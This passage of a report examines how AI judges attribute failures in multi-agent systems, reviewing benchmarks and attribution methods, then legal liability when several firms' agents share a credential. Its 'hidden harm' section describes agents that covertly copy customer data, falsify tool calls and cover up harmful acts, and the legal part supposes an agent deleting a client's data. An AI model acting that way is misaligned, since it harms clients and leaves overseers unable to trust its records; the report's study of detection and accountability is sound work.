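At best, the judges named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent, and going through it step by step worked best for finding the step.

Small errors add up in both slower methods. A step-by-step judge that wrongly stops at 5% of innocent steps has only a 38% chance of reaching step 20. Binary search on a 29-step log takes about five decisions, so a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time finds the right step in only about a third of logs.

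### How well do recent models do?

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on the same data. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI judges the 126 shorter logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both parts of the dataset. The last row of the table shows a small model with a "probe", a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

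| Judge | Tested by | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Zhao and colleagues | – | 12% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | – | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, repeated runs | Zhao and colleagues | – | 45–50% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zheng and colleagues | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
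| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Qwen 7B, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 30% | 13% | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B, with a probe | Zheng and colleagues | 62% | 48% | 61% | 29% |

The best judges now find the right step in about half of the short logs and a little over a third of the long ones. This is a large improvement on 14.2%, but a developer who relied on a judge alone would still look at the wrong step at least half the time.

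The ranking of the models is weak evidence of which is better. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues correspond to 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long logs is a single log. Opus 5's 95% confidence interval on those logs is about 21% to 54%. Zhao and colleagues likewise couldn't establish that GPT-5.5 was better than the next three judges.

Oddly, three of the five recent models that Zheng and colleagues tested named the right agent much more often in the long logs than in the short ones. One possible reason is that the long logs come from Magentic-One, which always has the same few agents, so a judge can do well by naming the one most often at fault.

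### How much the judge can see

The scores also depend on what the logs contain. Who&When records what agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they had received. Chen and colleagues found that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs. If even a perfect judge had to guess in those cases, it would score about 80%, so a score of 50% is somewhat better than it looks.

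To test the effect of missing information, Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with full records in a dataset called TraceElephant. They gave the records to an AI agent that could search them before answering:

| What the judge could use | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 66% | 30% |
| Full records, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

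Full records helped much more than rerunning the system. They matter more for finding the decisive step than for finding the responsible agent, probably because the agents' roles alone often suggest who was responsible. These figures aren't comparable with those for Who&When, because the logs, the judges and the definition of the decisive step all differ.

In these tests, the judge was also given the correct answer to the task the agents had failed. Without that answer, its accuracy with full records fell to 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for identifying the step. Investigators of a real incident usually know what harm occurred, but they may have no single correct answer to compare the run with.

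The labels are uncertain even with full records. Before the experts discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Planting errors to get firmer labels

The labels in Who&When depend on a judgment about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Nobody corrected each step and reran the system to check. A label may therefore identify a real mistake even though the agents would have failed anyway.

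*Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by starting with successful runs. It replays the beginning of a run exactly, plants an error, and lets the agents continue. It keeps the run only if it now fails, so the step that caused the failure is known (*ReCast*, 2026). This produced 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error.

| Dataset | Size | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
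| TRAIL | 148 runs | People |
| Who&When | 184 failures | People |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 runs | People |
| TraceElephant | 220 failures | People |
| Training data for *AgenTracer* | Over 2,000 pairs | Planted errors and replays |
| *Who&When Pro* | 12,326 failures | Planted errors that turned success into failure |

Planted errors have their own weakness because a judge may learn to detect the planting. Before testing its method on 1,228 failures from both Who&When datasets, *BLADE* (2026) had to remove information in the files that revealed where the errors were.

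Planted faults can also leave less obvious clues. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real runs by changing which earlier step a later one depended on. A simple check for an inconsistency left by the editing detected those faults perfectly and required no understanding of the task. They kept the data for diagnosis but gave it no weight as evidence. High scores on planted errors may therefore not carry over to natural ones, which can be vaguer and spread over several steps.

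### Can other methods beat a direct question?

Developers can train a model specifically for attribution. *AgenTracer*, for example, has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer was trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps. AgenTracer beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Those models are now several generations old, so the result doesn't show that a small specialised model would beat today's best general models.

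A2P ("abduct, act, predict") is a counterfactual method that prompts the judge to infer a hidden cause, imagine correcting it, and predict the result. This takes little compute, but the prediction may be wrong. Chen and colleagues instead had their agent propose likely steps and then rerun the system from those points. They gained only three percentage points, which suggests that the hard part may be choosing the right step to test.

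Spectrum analysis, which *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) includes in its survey of attribution methods, comes from software testing. Developers repeat a task many times and look for actions that are more common in failed runs. A common formula gives each action the score

failed runs with the action ÷ √(all failed runs × all runs with the action).

Suppose the shop repeats the clean-up 20 times on a copy of its database, and ten runs fail:

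| Action | Failed runs | Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sorts the tables by name | 10 | 10 | 10 ÷ √(10 × 20) = 0.71 |
| Checker skips the usage statistics | 9 | 1 | 9 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.90 |
| Cleaner apologises for an error | 10 | 0 | 10 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 1.00 |

The method correctly ranks Checker's omission above Planner's harmless habit, but it gives the highest score to the apology, which is a consequence of the failure. Someone still has to separate causes from consequences. The method also doesn't work for a harm that nobody can reproduce.

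Some methods organise the log before judging it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, which has a model write rules that a correct run should follow. AgentRx then checks each step against those rules and gives the judge a list of the results. Other methods build a graph of how steps depend on each other. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method, which models how an error spreads, had the best step accuracy of those it compared. It also reports a trade-off between naming the right step and naming the right agent. Accuracy on the two can differ because a judge that picks the wrong step may still pick the right agent.

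### Do models know more than their answers show?

Zheng and colleagues asked whether small models fail at this task because they lack the information they need or because they don't use it in their answers. For each step in a log, they recorded a model's internal activity at the end of that step. They then trained a probe to distinguish decisive steps from the rest, and used it to pick the highest-scoring step in each log it had not seen.

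With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best of three prompting methods on the same model. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer, which raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30%.

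The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model had none. The probe could have picked up regularities in the dataset, such as where errors usually occur, but it seems to use more than these. A different system that Zhao and colleagues trained on features of the runs reached only 21% on the short logs. Using the probe requires access to the model's internals, and nobody has shown a similar gap between probing and prompting in the strongest models.

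### Failures with more than one cause

The definition of a decisive error assumes that correcting one step is enough to prevent the failure, but overdetermination can make this false. In the leak of the customer list, correcting C's approval would have prevented the leak. If A and B had needed no approval, the run would have had no decisive error, but the judge would still have had to name one.

Attribution also depends on what counts as acting correctly. If Planner could have handled a task in several correct ways, but only some would have led to success, the investigator's answer about whether its step was decisive depends on which one they imagine.

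*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that competent analysts can reasonably disagree about which step is responsible for a failure. It has judges rank the steps and gives them credit for placing plausible ones near the top. Combining more answers from three models, up to ten from each, steadily improved the ranking.

A ranked list is also more practical for a developer who will read part of the log anyway. It is less useful for comparing models, because the evaluator has to decide how to divide one failure among several of them, for example by using Shapley shares.

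### From honest mistakes to hidden harm

Most failures in these datasets come from agents that made mistakes while trying to do their tasks. An agent that causes harm may also try to hide it, and three features of the methods make them poorly suited to such cases.

Failure attribution methods start from a known failure. An agent that completes its task but quietly copies customer data along the way will pass the test, so nobody will send its log to a judge. Even if someone did, the judge would be asked to find the decisive error, which is the mistake that made the task fail. The copying can't be that error, because it didn't stop the task from succeeding.

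Automated judges also depend on an accurate log. A convincing false entry, like the tool calls that some agents falsified in the Hugging Face incident, could lead a judge to blame the wrong agent.

Finally, a judge may be too willing to accept an agent's explanation. In the study by Hu and colleagues, weaker judges made excuses for agents even when nobody was trying to deceive the judges. METR's AI analysts often adopted the view of the agents they were studying, and METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

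A better test would plant harmful acts in otherwise successful runs, have the responsible agent cover them up, and include innocent agents that could plausibly be blamed. The closest existing test is probably Dai and colleagues' experiment with altered transcripts. Comparing the transcripts with a separate record worked far better than reading them carefully, so improving the judge may matter less than giving it records that the agents can't change.

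## What does the law do when it is unclear which agent caused the harm?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it isn't a legal person and has no money, so a claim for damages has to name the operator, the vendor or some other firm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

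Under AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not make the similar argument that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that someone else shares the blame.

For a court, then, identifying the agent is mainly a way to find the firm that should pay.

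### Three firms in one workspace

Suppose three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each run one agent in a workspace that holds a client company's data. All three agents log in with the same credential. One of them deletes the data, and restoring it costs the client $900,000. The log shows only the shared credential, so it doesn't identify which agent deleted the data.

Contracts might settle the matter, since each firm may have promised to protect the data or capped what it would pay. Assume that they don't, and that the court treats the deletion as damage to property. (American negligence law often excludes purely financial losses, and courts have disagreed about whether lost data count as property damage.)

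Normally the client must prove that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the loss. If the three agents are equally likely to have caused it, the probability for each is one third, so the client loses against all of them. Clearing Cedar wouldn't help, because Alder and Birch would then be at 50% each, and the client needs more than 50%. Courts have made several exceptions to avoid this result.

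### Two hunters and one shot

The best-known exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when both fired at a bird in his direction from 75 yards away. Both men were using the same type of gun and the same size of shot. One pellet hit Summers in the eye, and another hit his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and that pellet could have come from only one of their guns.

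The court found both men negligent and shifted the burden of proof to them. Each was liable for the whole injury unless he could show that he hadn't caused it. The court reasoned that otherwise both wrongdoers might escape liability and leave Summers with nothing. It added that defendants are ordinarily in a far better position to show which of them caused an injury.

The rule can apply to more than two people. Justia's *Orser v. George*, a later California case, states it for "one of two or more persons". But according to FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary*, the injured person must show that nobody else could have caused the harm.

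The client would have trouble with both conditions. First, it must show that all three firms were negligent, and running an agent in a shared workspace isn't negligent in itself. It could argue that each firm carelessly let its agent delete data without a backup or a person's approval. Sharing the credential may also have been careless, but it mainly made it impossible to identify which agent deleted the data. It contributed to the deletion only if that agent would otherwise have lacked permission.

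Second, the client must rule out everyone else who had the password, including its own staff and anyone who might have stolen it. Sharing the password makes this harder, though network records might show that the command came from one of the three firms' servers.

If the client meets both conditions, it can collect the full $900,000 from any of the firms, though only once. Alder could avoid liability by producing a transcript that doesn't contain the deletion, but it would have to convince the court that the transcript was complete.

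### Liability by market share

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), also from California's Supreme Court, concerned DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell's mother took it while pregnant, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't show which one made her mother's pills. The *Summers* rule didn't apply because she had sued only a few of the companies, and the one that made the pills might not have been among them.

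The court held that she could sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills. In 1988 the same court made clear that a company owed only its own share.

The workspace has no market shares, but a court could look for a substitute, such as each agent's share of all the delete commands. If Alder's agent issued 60% of them, Birch's 30% and Cedar's 10%, the firms would pay $540,000, $270,000 and $90,000.

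This would be much less fair than it was for DES. Over thousands of DES claims, a company with 10% of sales pays for about 10% of the harm, which is roughly what it caused. With a single deletion, two firms pay for something their agents didn't do, and no later cases offset the error. The DES pills also had the same formula, so their risks were about equal, whereas one firm's agent may be far more reliable than another's. Market shares would work better if near-identical agents from different sellers had harmed thousands of people.

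### An increased risk

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a third approach in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Medical experts couldn't tell which employer's asbestos had started the disease. The court held that each employer was liable because it had materially increased the risk.

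In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the court limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament restored full liability within months, but only for mesothelioma.

An English court would probably refuse to extend *Fairchild* to the workspace. Lord Rodger, one of the judges, limited the principle to cases where only scientific evidence could prove causation and current science couldn't provide it. In the workspace, the evidence of which agent sent a command is missing because the firms didn't give their agents separate credentials, not because of any limit in scientific knowledge.

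### Who pays if one firm can't?

Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the injured person the full amount, and a defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others. If one defendant can't pay, the solvent defendants bear the loss rather than the victim. The rule doesn't identify the wrongdoer, because it applies only after a court has found several defendants liable for the same harm.

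The table assumes that the client has met each rule's conditions and that the firms would otherwise split a joint debt equally.

| Approach | Who pays the $900,000 | If Cedar is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | Nobody, so the client bears the loss | No change |
| *Summers* | Any firm the client chooses, then $300,000 each | Alder and Birch pay $450,000 each |
| *Sindell*, by share of delete commands | Alder $540,000, Birch $270,000, Cedar $90,000 | The client loses $90,000 |
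| *Fairchild*, with full liability | Any firm that materially increased the risk, then $300,000 each | Alder and Birch pay $450,000 each |
| *Barker*, by share of risk | Each firm in proportion to the risk it created | The client loses Cedar's share |

Many American states have restricted joint and several liability. California has kept it for economic losses such as repair costs, but since 1986 defendants have owed only their own share of damages for pain and suffering.

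Defendants can also be jointly liable for acting together. The *Summers* opinion cites a rule that makes a person liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to someone else's wrongdoing. If the three agents had planned the deletion in messages to each other, the client might invoke this rule. The client would then have to argue that the firms knew what their agents knew, and it isn't clear that a court would agree.

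### If all three agents belong to one firm

Now suppose Alder runs all three agents. The client no longer needs to know which agent deleted the data, because Alder is the defendant in every case. The shared credential is enough to link the deletion to Alder, provided the client can rule out its own staff and outsiders.

The client may still have to prove that Alder was negligent, and that can depend on which agent deleted the data. If Alder had tested two of the agents carefully and the third not at all, it might be at fault only if the third deleted the data. The client could avoid this problem by basing its claim on a decision that affected all three, such as letting them run without backups.

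Alder also needs to know which agent caused the harm if it wants to recover money from someone else. For example, one agent may have run on a vendor's faulty product while the other two ran on Alder's own software.

### The EU's duties to keep logs and report incidents

Many of these disputes would be easier to resolve if firms had to keep good records. The EU's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit. The EU postponed the logging rules in July 2026.

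| Duty | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logging by high-risk systems | Record events automatically throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Keeping those logs | At least six months, for providers and deployers | The same dates |
| Reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems | Within 15 days at most, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |
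| Reporting serious incidents with the riskiest general-purpose models | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The logging rule may not solve the problem of shared credentials. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, but it doesn't mention recording which of several agents acted. It lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs only if those logs are under their control, so Alder's duty wouldn't cover a log that the client holds.

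The agents in the workspace probably aren't high-risk if they do ordinary office work. In that case, none of the three firms would have to keep logs under these rules, even after December 2027.

Sardianos and colleagues object more broadly that the duties are designed for an operator with its own logs, but when several organisations' agents work together, there may be no single party with the full record.

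The reporting duty is more useful to investigators in one respect, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires a provider to investigate a serious incident and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider may have to report before it has proved that its system caused the harm, because a reasonable likelihood that it did is enough. This duty formally applies already, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it may have little practical effect before then.

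For general-purpose models, the Commission's position is that reporting an incident isn't an admission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's AI Office, which supervises those models, can order some companies to keep all the data and documents it needs to check compliance. According to the law firm Cooley, the office has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, with some exceptions such as law enforcement. This would generally include agents that a large AI developer builds on its own models.

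Since 11 September 2026, a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. Injured people do not automatically receive these reports, so a claimant still needs a way to get evidence from the defendant.

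### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, provides one. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't negligent. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

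- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

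The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

The client in the workspace couldn't use any of this, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If the data were instead a family's photographs, the family could ask Alder, Birch and Cedar for their transcripts, and the court would presume that the agent of any firm that refused was defective. If the presumed defect was a tendency to delete files without permission, the court might also presume that the agent had caused the loss. If all three firms refused, they might all be liable, much as in *Summers*.

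This reading is untested, and a court might decide that the presumption connects a defect to damage only after the claimant has shown whose product was involved. The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult might not help either, since a one-in-three chance hardly makes it likely that any particular agent was responsible.

The directive covers manufacturers and some of their suppliers and sellers, but not everyone who runs an agent. A firm that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer, while a firm that only uses someone else's agent generally doesn't. The three-year limit for bringing a claim starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, who can be held liable, which allows for slow investigations. An absolute limit normally applies after ten years, regardless of what the person knows.

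Financial losses are a large gap in the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover them, and reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its AI agent causes.

Each EU country also has to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. In Germany, the new law covers AI systems and lost data from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a country writes the directive into its own law, claimants there generally can't rely on it directly against a private company.

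### The directive that the EU withdrew

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to the client. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, and it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced what the AI did, the court could have presumed a causal link between the two. The claimant would still have had to show that the AI's output caused the damage, so the shared credential would have remained a problem.

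The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments and lawmakers failed to agree on it. Recent incidents with agents have revived the idea. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the European lawmaker Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that supply an AI system. But *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

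### Claims over agents in the United States

American claimants mostly rely on older law. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone intentionally gained access to a computer. Intent is hard to prove against an operator whose agent broke in without being told to.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company that supplied screening software to many employers. In 2024 a federal court in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. If other courts accept this theory, a claimant could sometimes sue the supplier without working out which of its customers was at fault.

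In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user, with the user's permissions. The case raises the question of whether an agent has to identify itself, although the dispute is about access rather than damage.

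### Machine records in court

Whatever the legal basis of a claim, the court has to decide whether it can consider the logs and how far to trust them. In American federal courts, the party that offers a log must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence that the log is what the party claims. The party can do this by describing the system that produced the log and showing that the system gives accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify this in writing, or certify that a copy is genuine by comparing hashes. The log can then go before the jury, but the other side can still argue that it is wrong.

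Alder might accept that the workspace's log is accurate but deny that it identifies anyone. Alder could also question the log's timestamps, point to missing entries, or argue that an outsider had the password. Birch's and Cedar's transcripts would help the client answer these arguments, but both firms have a reason to produce records that blame someone else. Records from the vendors that hosted the models would be more independent.

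The rule against hearsay restricts the use of statements made outside court, but it covers only statements by people, so it does little to keep out machine records. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a location marker placed automatically by Google Earth wasn't hearsay. By the same logic, an agent's reasoning text might escape the rule, although it is much less reliable than a map marker. To address part of this problem, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, which would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony even when no expert presents it.

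Some methods of attribution would probably struggle to meet the standards for expert evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges may consider whether experts have tested a method, how often it is wrong and whether other specialists accept it. An AI model that finds the decisive step in only about half of failed runs would be hard to defend. Comparing a transcript with an independent record would be easier to explain and check.

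Challenging a record also requires access to the system behind it. Sardianos and colleagues note that defendants often can't inspect the proprietary systems that produce evidence against them. They add that the EU's rules leave admissibility to each country's procedural law.

The British Post Office scandal shows how badly attribution can go wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted in cases that relied on data from Horizon, an accounting system with serious faults. For much of that time, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. In 2019, a judge found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the person running it knowing. Courts had therefore treated the accounts as proof of what one person had done even though, as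 with a shared credential, someone else could have made the entries.

Sometimes the log no longer exists. American federal courts can impose measures to make up for the loss of electronic records that a party should have kept once it expected a lawsuit. They may also tell a jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, but only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. A firm whose agents routinely erase their logs after a day may therefore avoid the harshest penalty. The EU's new directive is stricter, because its presumption for failing to disclose evidence has no explicit requirement of intent.

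### Should operators pay even when they were careful?

Strict liability makes an operator pay for the harm its agents cause even if it took every reasonable precaution, while fault-based liability makes it pay only if it was careless.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) makes the best economic argument for strict liability. A firm that pays only for harm caused by its carelessness has a reason to be careful, but no reason to do less of a risky activity. Suppose each run of a cleaning agent earns the operator $50 and, even with proper care, causes an average of $60 of harm to others. A careful operator will keep running the agent if it pays only for harm caused by carelessness, but will stop or find a safer design if it has to pay for all the harm.

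Strict liability also reduces the need for detailed evidence. If Alder runs all three agents, the client only needs to show that one of them deleted the data. Nobody has to work out why the agent did so or whether Alder should have foreseen the deletion.

However, strict liability only removes the need to prove fault. The client still has to prove causation, which means showing which of the three firms' agents was responsible. In *Machines Without Principals*, which is mainly about self-driving cars, Vladeck (2014) suggests that firms working towards a common end should share liability as a "common enterprise", so the injured person wouldn't have to divide the blame among them. The European Parliament made a related proposal in 2020, asking for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI and joint liability where there were several operators.

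*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) makes a strong opposing argument that the law shouldn't discourage people from using an automated system that is safer than a person. It therefore proposes judging the system's acts for negligence, as a court would judge a person's.

Suppose that human administrators, despite reasonable care, wrongly delete a $900,000 database in one of every 1,000 jobs, and agents do so in one of every 5,000. If operators were strictly liable only for harm caused by agents, an operator would pay an average of $180 per agent job. Human mistakes would cause an average of $900 of harm per job, but the operator would pay nothing for them because the humans weren't negligent. If the costs were otherwise equal, the operator would choose the humans and cause five times as much harm.

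Applying strict liability to human mistakes too would remove this distortion, but it would change a large part of existing law. Abbott's approach needs much more evidence about the agent, because a court can't compare an agent's act with what a reasonable person would have done unless it knows which agent acted, what information it had and what it was trying to do.

For the shared workspace, joint liability seems the better rule for firms that choose to share a credential, at least when each of their agents has permission to delete data. The firms can usually avoid this liability easily by using separate credentials, while the client can do little to reconstruct the missing evidence. The main objection is that a small firm with a reliable agent could owe the full $900,000 if its larger partners were insolvent.

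Joint liability also doesn't give every firm a reason to keep good records. If nobody has records, each firm ends up paying $300,000 for the deletion. A firm with reliable records would pay $900,000 if its agent was responsible and nothing if it wasn't. If the chance that its agent was responsible is one in three, it pays the same on average either way. Firms with safer agents therefore gain by keeping records, but firms with more dangerous agents lose. A duty to keep logs, or a presumption against firms that can't produce them, would remove the advantage of not having records.
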